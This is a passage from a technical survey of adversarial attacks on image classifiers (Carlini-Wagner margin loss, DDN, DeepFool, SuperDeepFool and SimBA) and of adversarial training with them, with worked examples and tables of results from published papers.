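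$$L_{CW}(x', y) = -Z_y(x') + \max_{i \ne y} Z_i(x')$$

This attack doesn't require a search for c, because the budget already limits the perturbation. Each step uses one gradient, as in ordinary PGD. Papers often call the attack "CW" or "C&W", although it doesn't minimise the perturbation.

Cross-entropy can be higher for a perturbation that leaves the label right than for one that makes it wrong, and the margin loss corrects this. It subtracts the correct class's logit from its closest rival's, which gives the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and its closest rival 0.30, while another gives them 0.45 and 0.50. Cross-entropy is higher for the first, but the margin loss is higher for the second, which fools the network: log(0.50/0.45) ≈ 0.11, compared with log(0.30/0.40) ≈ −0.29. The gradient of the margin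 loss also doesn't vanish when the logits are very large, a problem that had protected distilled networks from earlier attacks.

*Robust Federated Inference* (2025), which studies systems that combine the outputs of several models when some may be hostile, chose PGD with the margin loss because it produced stronger attacks than cross-entropy. The results are less clear for training. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) recommends the margin loss for generating training examples and finds that it helps most when the attack has only one step. Its evidence for this is a set of plots in which the loss around a CIFAR-10 image is slightly flatter after training with the margin loss.

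*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared several losses for generating the training examples. It tested the networks first with 40-step PGD on the margin loss, then with AutoAttack and another attack that targets different wrong classes. Between the first test and the second, accuracy fell much more for networks trained with the margin loss than for those trained with cross-entropy. The larger drop is a sign of gradient masking, a serious drawback of training with the margin loss.

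In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), networks were trained on examples from PGD on the cross-entropy loss. As the training budget rose above about 0.075, they became more accurate against that attack but less accurate against PGD on the margin loss. The paper attributes this to the two losses leading the search in different directions.

### DDN, a faster search for the smallest change

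Rony and colleagues kept the goal of a minimal L2 perturbation and removed the slow search over c. Their attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), handles the direction of the perturbation separately from its length. Each step

1. computes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, scales it to a fixed length, and adds it to the perturbation;
2. makes the permitted length 5% shorter if the current input already fools the network, and 5% longer if it doesn't;
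3. rescales the perturbation to that length and clips the pixels to their valid range.

At the end, DDN returns the smallest perturbation that fooled the network.

On the small classifier, the gradient always points the same way, so the first step finds the right direction and only the length needs adjusting. The length starts near 1 and shrinks by 5% at a time. After 37 reductions it reaches 0.157, just short of the boundary at 0.160, and the label is correct again. The length then moves back and forth across the boundary. An increase followed by a reduction multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so each pair of steps shortens it by only 0.25%.

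The table compares DDN with the nine-value Carlini-Wagner setting in untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset.

| Dataset | Attack | Gradients per image | Average L2 perturbation | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 54,007 | 1.396 | 857 seconds |
| MNIST | DDN | 100 | 1.456 | 1.5 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 36,009 | 0.154 | 1,793 seconds |
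| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 100 | 0.150 | 4.7 seconds |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | 21,309 | 0.469 | 35 hours |
| ImageNet | DDN | 100 | 0.383 | 10 minutes |

DDN's perturbations were slightly larger than Carlini-Wagner's on MNIST and smaller on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although DDN failed on 0.4% of the ImageNet images. On the small CIFAR-10 network, generating an epoch of examples would take about four minutes with DDN, compared with 25 hours with Carlini-Wagner. DDN still computes ten times as many gradients as ten-step PGD.

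Rony and colleagues generated new DDN examples at every training step and capped the length of the perturbations at 2.4 on MNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. If the nearest adversarial example lay beyond the cap, they shortened its perturbation to fit. To save time on CIFAR-10, they trained a WideResNet-28-10 on unaltered images for 200 epochs, then on DDN examples for only 30.

They used Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and 1,000-step DDN to compare the results with those of the public networks of Mądry and colleagues. An input counted as robust at a given budget only if all three attacks needed a larger perturbation.

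| Dataset | Training | Accuracy at smaller L2 budget | Accuracy at larger L2 budget | Average smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (budgets 1.5 and 2.0) | Ordinary | 40.8% | 9.2% | 1.38 |
| MNIST | PGD, L-infinity | 67.3% | 38.6% | 1.69 |
| MNIST | DDN | 87.2% | 74.8% | 2.45 |
| CIFAR-10 (budgets 0.5 and 1.0) | Ordinary | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, L-infinity | 56.1% | 24.4% | 0.66 |
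| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 67.6% | 39.9% | 0.86 |

The DDN-trained networks were also slightly more accurate on unaltered images, at 99.0% on MNIST and 89.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.5% and 87.3% for the PGD-trained ones. But Mądry and colleagues had trained their networks to resist L-infinity perturbations, and this test measured L2 perturbations. DDN's advantage may therefore come from training in the norm used in the test rather than from searching for the smallest change.

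The RobustBench leaderboard of Croce and colleagues allows a fairer comparison. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the DDN-trained CIFAR-10 network keeps 66.44% accuracy under AutoAttack, only about a point below the original figure, so its robustness doesn't seem to depend on masked gradients. Two smaller networks trained with L2 versions of PGD do slightly better, a ResNet-50 with 69.24% and a ResNet-18 with 67.68%. DDN training capped perturbations at twice the test budget, which may have lowered its accuracy at 0.5, and the training recipes differ in other ways. Still, these figures give no reason to prefer the minimal-perturbation search to PGD when both use the same norm. A much larger network from 2023, trained partly on generated images, reaches 84.97%.

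### Does the strongest attack make the best training attack?

The argument for training on the strongest attack starts from the min-max formula, in which a better inner search gives a more useful update. When the search is too weak, as in FGSM and PGD₀, networks can learn to resist the attack without becoming robust. This seems to imply that Carlini-Wagner would be the best attack to train on if computing power were unlimited.

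Carlini-Wagner is good at finding small perturbations, but not at raising the loss within a budget. On the small classifier, the loss is 0.69 at the decision boundary, but moving the input three times as far in the same direction, to the edge of an L2 budget of 0.5, would raise it to about 1.52. Raising κ would increase the loss by requiring the network to be more wrong, but κ doesn't limit how far the input moves, so a value that exactly used up the budget on one image would exceed it on another and fall short on a third.

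Rony and colleagues acknowledge that training on the closest adversarial example lacks the theoretical guarantee of the min-max approach. They argue that PGD only approximates the worst case, so the two approaches have to be compared experimentally. Their intuition is that each update pushes the boundary a little farther from the training image, wherever it currently lies.

DDN training also becomes more like training with a fixed-budget attack as the network improves. On the finished MNIST network, the median smallest perturbation was 2.55, above the cap of 2.4, so more than half of the test digits had no known adversarial example within the cap. If the training digits behaved similarly, most of the perturbed examples used late in training lay at the full permitted distance and hadn't yet changed the network's predicted label. DDN training is therefore imperfect evidence about the effect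 of training on examples just past the decision boundary.

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* provides a more direct test with friendly adversarial training, which runs PGD within a fixed budget but stops soon after the network misclassifies the image, to avoid the highest loss. On RobustBench, a WideResNet-34-10 trained this way keeps 53.51% accuracy under attack at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network of the same size. On unaltered images, their accuracies are 84.52% and 84.92% respectively. These differences are too small to rank the methods, but the similar results suggest that a training example doesn't need the highest possible loss to be useful.

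The computation required counts more heavily against the full Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of gradients per image from about 90 to 36,009 shortened the average perturbation by about a tenth. Using the same computation for more training images or a larger network would very probably improve robustness more, as it did for the PGD-trained record holders. The full attack is much easier to justify as a test of a finished network, because a developer then needs to run it only once per image.

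## Training with DeepFool, which steps to the nearest boundary

Like Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool looks for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the label, but it usually needs only a few steps. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) derived the attack from the geometry of linear classifiers and also tried it for training.

### A projection, repeated

A linear classifier with coefficients w has a flat boundary, where f = 0. The shortest way there is straight across, along w. Moving the input by −t·w lowers f by t‖w‖², so the attack needs t = f(x)/‖w‖². The perturbation is therefore

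$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

which projects the input onto the boundary. On the small classifier, f is 0.6, w is (3, −2, 1) and ‖w‖² is 14. The perturbation is −(0.129, −0.086, 0.043), with a length of 0.160. Carlini-Wagner reaches the same point after searching for the right value of c, while DeepFool computes it in one step.

On a real network, DeepFool replaces f with its linear approximation at the current point, projects onto the approximate boundary, and repeats until the label changes. For a classifier with two labels, this is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. Suppose f(x) = x² − 0.36, with one feature and a boundary at x = 0.6. From x = 0.8, the first two steps reach 0.625 and 0.6005, and later steps get closer to 0.6 without crossing it. DeepFool therefore makes the total perturbation 2% longer, which here moves the input across the boundary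 to 0.596.

With more than two classes, there are several boundaries to choose from. Let c be the class that the network predicts for the original input, and Z the logits. Each step of the attack

1. computes, for every other class k, the gradient difference gₖ = ∇Zₖ − ∇Z꜀;
2. estimates the distance to that class's boundary as (Z꜀ − Zₖ)/‖gₖ‖;
3. picks the class l with the smallest distance and moves the input by

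$$\frac{Z_c - Z_l}{\|g_l\|_2^2}\,g_l$$

DeepFool moves towards the class with the nearest boundary, which may not be the class with the second-highest logit. Suppose class A's logit trails the top logit by 2 and its gradient difference has length 10, so its boundary is about 0.2 away. If class B's logit trails by only 1 but its gradient difference has length 2, its boundary is about 0.5 away, so DeepFool moves towards A.

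An L-infinity version of DeepFool divides by the sum of the absolute values of gₖ and moves every feature by the same amount. On the small classifier, it changes each feature by 0.6/6 = 0.1, which is the FGSM perturbation with the budget computed automatically.

DeepFool is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it typically fooled a network in fewer than three steps. It took four to ten times as long as FGSM. On one CIFAR-10 network it took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with more than 50 seconds for an older optimisation method. DeepFool is therefore fast enough to generate new examples during training, though the first experiment used stored ones.

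### The fine-tuning experiment of 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took four trained networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, and altered the training images once with DeepFool. They then trained each network for five more epochs on the altered images alone, at half the previous learning rate. For comparison, they did the same with FGSM, using the smallest perturbation size that made the network misclassify 90% of images.

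They measured robustness as the average length of the DeepFool perturbation divided by the length of the image. Training on DeepFool examples raised it by about 50% on MNIST and about 40% for Network in Network (NIN), one of the CIFAR-10 networks. Training on FGSM examples sometimes lowered it. The two attacks also had opposite effects on errors on unaltered test images:

| Network | No adversarial examples | DeepFool examples | FGSM examples |
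|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues blamed the size of the FGSM perturbations. To test this, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by 1, 2 and 3 and fine-tuned a network on each set. The larger the perturbations, the less robust the network became. They also showed a handwritten 1 that looked more like a 7 as its perturbation grew, and a network trained on such an image with the label 1 learns a mistake.

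### Do oversized perturbations do harm?

The scaling test is better evidence than the comparison with FGSM, because it changes the size of the perturbations while keeping their direction. But both experiments used DeepFool to measure the result, so a network that had merely learned to make DeepFool overestimate the distance to the boundary would also have scored well.

DeepFool can overestimate robustness even on an ordinary network. Rony and colleagues ran it for up to 100 steps on an MNIST network and found adversarial examples for only 75.4% of the digits. At an L2 budget of 1.5, the network's accuracy was 81.8% under DeepFool and 42.1% under Carlini-Wagner. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who introduced DeepFool, also warned about measuring robustness with weak attacks. When they fine-tuned a network on FGSM examples, the benefit looked larger when measured with FGSM than with DeepFool.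 The same caution applies to measuring DeepFool training with DeepFool.

The FGSM perturbations were large compared with DeepFool's. For LeNet on MNIST, they were on average five times as long, and as long as the image itself. But their largest change to any pixel was about 0.26 of the image's highest value, and Mądry and colleagues later trained a robust MNIST network with PGD at a budget of 0.3. For NIN, the largest change was 0.024, below the now usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or 0.031. If the fine-tuning used the same budgets, size alone can't explain why it failed. Other likely causes are the single-step attack, the stored examples, the absence of unaltered images and the small size of the networks, which has also made PGD training fail.

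Later experiments show that perturbations don't always have to stay close to the boundary. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST that replaced half of each training batch with PGD examples. This training moved the boundary farther from the unaltered images in both the L2 and L-infinity norms.

Oversized perturbations can still ruin training. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) trained CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at several L-infinity budgets. Training at 16/255 gave 46.1% accuracy under attack at 8/255, almost the same as training at 8/255, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.1% to 68.9%. At 24/255 training failed, and the network did little better than guessing among the ten classes. When the budget instead grew gradually to 24/255 over the first 50 epochs, training worked, with 58.4%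 accuracy on unaltered images and 41.1% under attack at 8/255. The limit on perturbation size therefore lies well beyond the nearest boundary and depends on how the budget is increased during training.

### The same loss for every image

Training at the boundary has a weakness of its own. At a tie between two classes, both have the same probability. If the other classes have almost none, each of the two has a probability of one half, and the cross-entropy loss is

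$$-\ln \tfrac{1}{2} = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$$

The budget doesn't appear in this calculation. A defender who allows perturbations three times as large gets the same DeepFool example with the same loss. (If other classes keep some probability, the loss is higher. With 0.4 for each of the tied classes and 0.2 for the rest, it is 0.92.)

The loss also doesn't depend on how far away the boundary was. Consider three inputs to the small classifier, with f at 0.1, 0.6 and 3. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 lowers f by 0.6 and produces losses of about 0.97, 0.69 and 0.09, so the most vulnerable input has the most influence on training and the safest has almost none. DeepFool moves all three inputs to the boundary, where each has a loss of about 0.69. Its training loss therefore barely changes as the network becomes more robust, and an input that is already safe gets as much weight as one that a slight change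 would flip.

Training on a boundary example also changes the weights less than training on one deeper in the wrong class. With two classes, the slope of the loss with respect to f equals the probability of the wrong label, which is 0.5 at the boundary. At a budget of 0.3, FGSM would take the input at f = 0.6 to f = −1.2, where the slope is 0.77.

Several researchers have addressed the equal weighting of images. *BulletTrain* (2021) argues that images with a wide enough margin gain less from adversarial training than those an attack can still flip. *Deep Defense* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2018) added a penalty to the training loss to lengthen DeepFool's perturbations. A few extremely robust images dominated a linear penalty, so the researchers chose an exponential one, which concentrates on images with unusually short perturbations.

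DeepFool moves an image away from the label the network currently gives it, so it may carry a misclassified image into its correct class. Yan and colleagues therefore reversed the penalty for misclassified images to bring the boundary closer.

### Why the boundary may still be the right place to train

The updates can still be useful when the loss is constant, because training follows the loss's gradient, not its value. Ding and colleagues call the distance from an image to the boundary the margin. They proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, the direction in the weights that increases the margin fastest is the one that lowers the loss fastest at the nearest boundary point.

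On the small classifier, the margin is f(x)/‖w‖, and its derivatives with respect to the three coefficients are (0.099, 0.157, 0.122). DeepFool's altered input, before the overshoot, is (0.371, 0.586, 0.457), which also gives the derivatives of f at that input with respect to the coefficients. Dividing these by ‖w‖ = √14 gives the derivatives of the margin. The two sets of derivatives therefore point in the same direction, so a small gradient step that raises f at the DeepFool example also increases the margin as directly as possible.

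The same analysis gives a reason to be careful with a fixed budget. If the budget is smaller than an image's margin, lowering the worst-case loss raises a lower bound on the margin. If the budget is larger, lowering that loss raises only an upper bound, so the nearest boundary may stay where it is or even move closer. This is consistent with the success of gradually increasing the budget to 24/255.

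Ding and colleagues built max-margin adversarial (MMA) training on this result. For every correctly classified image, MMA runs PGD at a distance saved from the previous epoch, then searches along the resulting direction for the boundary. It trains on that boundary point only if the point lies closer than a chosen maximum, so images already far enough from the boundary don't take up training effort. Misclassified images stay unaltered. One third of the training objective is the loss on unaltered images. Without it, the loss became so flat around each image that the boundary was hard to find with PGD.

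The table compares MMA with fixed-budget training on CIFAR-10. The attacks combined PGD from many random starts with examples made on other networks.

| Training | Unaltered | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 1.56% |
| PGD, budget 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 7.01% |
| MMA, maximum 12/255 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% | 1.43% |
| MMA, maximum 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 4.77% |
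| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 3.57% |

MMA's main advantage is that it tolerates a poorly chosen maximum distance. It still gave a useful result with a maximum of 32/255, far beyond what any of these networks can withstand, while PGD training failed at 24/255. But TRADES had almost the same accuracy as MMA on unaltered images and was nearly six points more robust at 8/255, so in that comparison, choosing a better loss mattered more than choosing a separate distance for each image.

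Ding and colleagues also tracked the margins of 500 training images. After PGD training at an L2 budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images still had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. They describe PGD training as giving up on hard images. However, a budget of 2.5 is five times the usual one, which puts PGD training at a disadvantage in this comparison.

Friendly adversarial training compromises between the two approaches by stopping PGD soon after the label changes. If the label never changes, it runs all the steps and keeps the resulting high-loss example. This avoids DeepFool's equal weighting, because a fragile image gives an example just past the boundary and a robust image gives one with a loss below ln 2.

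*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* attributes the benefit of friendly training to avoiding a problem inside the network, where full PGD examples from one class can end up among the images of another and force the network to separate a mixture. In its CIFAR-10 experiments with a ResNet-18, ordinary PGD training failed at budgets above about 0.06 (15/255), while friendly training tolerated larger ones. As more steps were allowed after the label changed, accuracy on unaltered images fell steadily, but robust accuracy stopped improving after about two extra steps.

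On a WideResNet-32-10, friendly training with a perturbation limit of 8/255 reached 89.34% accuracy on unaltered images and 46.13% against 20-step PGD, compared with 87.30% and 45.80% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. With the training limit raised to 16/255, friendly training reached 87.00% and 49.86%. Stopping the attack early also saves computation, especially at the start of training, when a step or two is often enough to fool the network.

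These results suggest that examples near the boundary are useful if the method also selects which images need them. So far, methods that do this have matched fixed-budget training more often than they have clearly beaten it.

### When the margin is only an estimate

A defender could skip the adversarial examples and train directly for a larger DeepFool distance. Yan and colleagues did this by differentiating through the attack's steps. On an ImageNet ResNet, the average relative perturbation rose by 49%, from 0.00163 to 0.00243, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Standard adversarial training has a much larger effect. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, used DeepFool to compare two ImageNet ResNet-50s. The average perturbation was 0.209 on the normally trained network and 3.618 on the adversarially trained one, about 17 times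 as large.

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues proposed a faster method that uses only DeepFool's first distance estimate, which is the difference between two logits divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) compared it with Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), a later method that finds the boundary iteratively and, like MMA, computes how the margin changes with the weights. They trained a VGG-16, an older and fairly small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and tested it at 8/255. The PGD column gives accuracy against AutoAttack's version of PGD, run on the ordinary loss.

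| Training | Unaltered | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| One-step margin estimate | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| The same, after ordinary training and with an exponential penalty | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| Iterative margin estimate | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The defence in the third row looks best when tested only with PGD, but AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to almost zero. Estimating the distance to the boundary more accurately didn't help either. Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART succeeds because it computes the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights more accurately.

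A likely reason for the gap between the PGD and AutoAttack scores is that Elsayed and colleagues, to save computation, treat the gradient difference as a constant when updating the weights. Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies both the logit difference and the gradient difference by ten, so the real distance to the boundary stays the same. But when the gradient difference is held constant, larger logits appear to increase the margin, so training can lower its loss by inflating them. Very large logits are a known cause of gradient masking, which would explain the gap.

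DyART's 33.24% is an improvement, but Brooks and colleagues didn't train the same network with PGD, so their results can't show whether the margin approach is better than the standard one.

### SuperDeepFool

DeepFool's perturbations are often longer than necessary, which matters for any method that relies on finding the nearest boundary. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, identified two faults in DeepFool.

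The first is overshooting. With f(x) = x² − 0.36 again, an input at x = 0.3 is 0.3 from the boundary at x = 0.6, but the first projection lands at 0.75. The label has changed, so DeepFool stops after moving the input 0.45. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, many perturbations still changed the label when the researchers shortened them by nearly a tenth.

DeepFool's second fault is the direction of its perturbations. The shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, so the perturbation should be parallel to the gradient at the boundary, with a cosine of 1 between them. DeepFool's cosine averaged 0.89 on the small LeNet but only 0.14 on the ResNet-18 and 0.21 on a WideResNet-28-10. The small networks of 2015 may therefore have made DeepFool look more accurate than it is on larger ones.

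SuperDeepFool adds a correction. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, computes the gradient difference w at the point x̃ it has reached, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along w:

$$x \leftarrow x_0 + \frac{(\tilde{x}-x_0)\cdot w}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

Here x₀ is the original input. If DeepFool has moved two features by (0.3, 0.4) and w points along the second feature, the correction changes the perturbation to (0, 0.4), shortening it from 0.5 to 0.4. If the network gives the original label again, the attack runs DeepFool from the new point and repeats the correction.

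On an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, this reduced the median perturbation from 0.26 to 0.09 and increased the number of gradients from 14 to 25. DDN, the faster L2 attack by Rony and colleagues, reached 0.13 with 100 gradients.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues then trained the same type of network on SuperDeepFool examples and compared it with the public DDN-trained network. Both networks had first been trained on unaltered images for 200 epochs. The accuracies below are for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images attacked with AutoAttack.

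| Test | DDN training | SuperDeepFool training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| L2 budget 0.3 | 78.1% | 83.1% |
| L2 budget 0.4 | 73.0% | 79.7% |
| L2 budget 0.5 | 67.5% | 68.1% |
| L2 budget 0.6 | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| L-infinity budget 8/255 | 29.6% | 38.1% |

The network trained with SuperDeepFool does better in every test than the one trained with DDN. Its median smallest perturbation, measured by SuperDeepFool, is 1.01 compared with 0.73, and its loss surface is less curved. These gains may come from differences in training rather than from the better attack, since SuperDeepFool training allowed perturbations of up to 2.6 and lasted 60 epochs, while DDN training capped them at 1.0 and lasted 30. The advantage also varies strangely with the budget, falling from 6.7 points at 0.4 to 0.6 points at 0.5. At the standard L2 budget of 0.5, the SuperDeepFool network is no more robust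 than the smaller networks trained with L2 versions of PGD.

Adversarial training may also make DeepFool faster. In the ResNet-50 experiment, Rahmati and colleagues found that DeepFool took a median of four steps on the ordinary network and two on the adversarially trained one, and the maximum fell from 15 to four. They attribute this to the trained network's more linear behaviour, which makes DeepFool's approximation accurate over longer distances. If the same happens during training, DeepFool examples would take less time to compute as the network improves. Examples in friendly training take more time as the network improves, because PGD has to cover a growing distance in steps of fixed size.

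Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report the opposite trend for another pair of ResNet-50s, where DeepFool used an average of 23 gradients on the ordinary network and 34 on the adversarially trained one. On the adversarially trained network, DeepFool's median perturbation was 1.36, compared with 0.80 for SuperDeepFool, so DeepFool's perturbations were still much larger than necessary.

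## Training with SimBA, which needs only the network's scores

SimBA uses only the class probabilities that a network returns, not its gradients. This makes it a score-based attack, suited to an attacker who can only query the network. A defender can compute gradients, so the reasons to train with SimBA are less obvious.

### A random direction, tried both ways

The attack needs a set of orthonormal directions, which means that each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. For an untargeted attack, Guo and colleagues repeat these steps until the label changes or the queries run out:

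1. Draw a direction q at random from those not yet used.
2. Add s·q to the current input, where s is the step size, and query the network. Keep the change if the probability of the correct class falls.
3. If it doesn't fall, try subtracting s·q instead, and keep that change if it helps.
4. If neither change helps, discard the direction.

The second query is often unnecessary, so SimBA uses 1.4 to 1.5 queries per direction on average.

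In the simplest set of directions, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. On the small classifier f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.4, the directions are the three features. With steps of 0.11, lowering x₁ reduces f by 0.33, raising x₂ reduces it by 0.22, and lowering x₃ reduces it by 0.11. The attack needs all three changes, in any order, to bring f from 0.6 to below 0. It ends with f at −0.06, at a distance of 0.11 × √3 ≈ 0.191 from the original input. Three accepted steps can take three to six queries. Here they take five because SimBA always tries adding the step first, which works only for x₂.

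FGSM with a budget of 0.11 would end at the same point. Both attacks move every feature equally far, regardless of its influence, so the perturbation is longer than the minimum of 0.160. With steps of 0.1, SimBA would bring f only to 0 and run out of directions before changing the label.

The step size also limits the length of the perturbation. After T steps, the perturbation is

$$\delta_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t q_t$$

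where αₜ is s, −s or 0. The directions are at right angles and have length 1, so the squared length is simply the sum of the squared steps:

$$\|\delta_T\|_2^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t^2 \le T s^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|\delta_T\|_2 \le s\sqrt{T}$$

Halving the step size allows four times as many steps for the same L2 length. Guo and colleagues used steps of 0.2, and at that size the usual L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 allows only six accepted steps. An L-infinity budget is easier to stay within because SimBA uses each pixel direction at most once, so no feature moves by more than the step size s.

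Another set of directions comes from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes an image as a sum of waves, so each direction is a wave pattern across the whole image. Guo and colleagues started with the lowest eighth of the frequencies, whose patterns vary slowly, and added higher ones if they had tried all of those. On a ResNet-50, either adding or subtracting the direction lowered the correct class's probability for 98% of the low-frequency directions they sampled, compared with 73% of pixel directions.

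### Hundreds or thousands of queries per image

Guo and colleagues attacked ordinary ResNet-50 networks, using 1,000 images from each dataset.

| Dataset and goal | Directions | Success rate | Average queries | Average L2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, any wrong label | Pixel | 98.6% | 1,665 | 3.98 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | Low-frequency | 97.8% | 1,283 | 3.06 |
| ImageNet, random target label | Pixel | 100% | 7,899 | 9.53 |
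| ImageNet, random target label | Low-frequency | 96.5% | 8,824 | 7.04 |
| CIFAR-10, random target label | Pixel | 100% | 322 | 2.04 |
| CIFAR-10, random target label | Low-frequency | 100% | 353 | 2.21 |

A few difficult images raise the average query counts. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the median attack took 944 queries with pixel directions and 582 with low-frequency ones. SimBA also worked on Google's image-labelling service, which returns only its top labels and their probabilities. Within 5,000 queries, it removed the original top three labels from about 70% of 50 images.

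*Square Attack* (2019), which introduced the random search now used in AutoAttack, reports that with more iterations SimBA's success rate eventually stops rising, while Square Attack's keeps improving. This may be because SimBA never tries the same direction twice.

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021) proved in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* that a slightly modified SimBA is the same as Stochastic Three Points, a known method for optimising a function without its derivatives. The modified attack always tries a step both ways along a direction, even if the first raises the loss, and may draw the same direction again. At each iteration, it compares the loss at three points, the current input and one step either way, and keeps the point with the highest loss.

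The equivalence gives SimBA a theoretical guarantee. Let n be the number of features, Δ the most that the loss can rise from its starting value, and M a limit on how quickly its gradient can change. With pixel directions and a step size below ρ/(nM), the attack can expect to reach a point where the absolute slopes sum to less than ρ if the number of steps B satisfies

$$B > \frac{\Delta}{\left(\frac{\rho}{n} - \frac{M s}{2}\right)s}$$

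As s approaches its limit, the right-hand side falls towards 2n²MΔ/ρ². If the other quantities stay the same, doubling the number of features quadruples the number of steps, each of which takes two queries. SimBA needs this many steps because a query tests only one direction, while one backward pass gives the slopes of all features.

This guarantee gives a number of queries sufficient to reach a flat point of the loss, but fewer may be enough, and reaching a flat point does not necessarily change the label. The number of queries actually needed can also grow more slowly with the number of features than the guarantee suggests. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size of 224 × 224 has 49 times as many features as a CIFAR-10 image, but the targeted attacks with pixel directions needed only about 25 times as many queries. This comparison is rough because the two datasets also differ in their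 number of classes.

Even the CIFAR-10 count of 322 queries per image is high for training, since attacking all 50,000 training images once takes about 16 million forward passes. A forward pass takes roughly a third of the computation of an ordinary training step, so SimBA training would need more than 100 times as much computation as ordinary training, compared with about nine times for ten-step PGD. Untargeted attacks on a million ImageNet photographs would take about 1.7 billion forward passes per epoch.

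The CIFAR-10 estimate could be too high, because it comes from targeted attacks and untargeted ones usually need fewer queries. But the average perturbation was about four times the usual L2 budget, and staying within that budget would require smaller steps. The attack would probably also need more queries as the network became more robust. The queries for one image must run in sequence, though a developer can attack many images in parallel.

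*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) compares SignHunter, another score-based attack, with PGD, which uses gradients. SignHunter lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 47.16% with 5,000 forward passes per image, while PGD lowered it to 45.71% with 200 gradient steps. Score-based attacks can therefore find nearly as many adversarial examples as gradient-based ones, but they need far more computation.

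### What queries offer a defender who has gradients

Some systems contain a part with no useful gradient, such as JPEG compression, which rounds values. SimBA can attack the whole system because it needs only the final scores. In *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), SimBA fooled an ImageNet network behind JPEG compression on 96.0% of images, with an average of 763 queries. A defender could train on such examples, but it usually takes less computation to replace the part with no useful gradient with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, as Athalye and colleagues did to break several defences.

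SimBA can also find adversarial examples despite gradient masking. After catastrophic overfitting, for example, it may find the misclassified points that a full FGSM step jumps over, because it checks the network's output after every small change. But very large logits can defeat SimBA too, because small changes then don't measurably lower the probability of the correct class, and SimBA rejects them all. A defender can avoid this by running SimBA on the logits instead, which an outside attacker may not be able to see.

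A third possible advantage is variety, since SimBA's random directions produce different examples on each run. There is little reason to expect this to help much, because variety doesn't seem to be why random starts help FGSM training. SimBA also shares a weakness with DeepFool, which is that it stops as soon as the label changes, so its examples end just past the decision boundary. On the small classifier, the final loss is 0.72, compared with 0.69 at the boundary.

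### Training a stop-sign detector on SimBA examples

Studies that train networks on SimBA or similar score-based attacks seem to be rare. *From Attack to Defense* (Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2024) reports that training ImageNet networks with 500 adversarial examples helped against SimBA. The paper doesn't name the attack that produced the examples, so we can't tell from this result what training on SimBA itself would do.

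The closest experiment is in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trained YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on 416 stop-sign images altered by SimBA. It used a contrastive loss, which trains the network to represent two versions of the same image similarly and different images differently.

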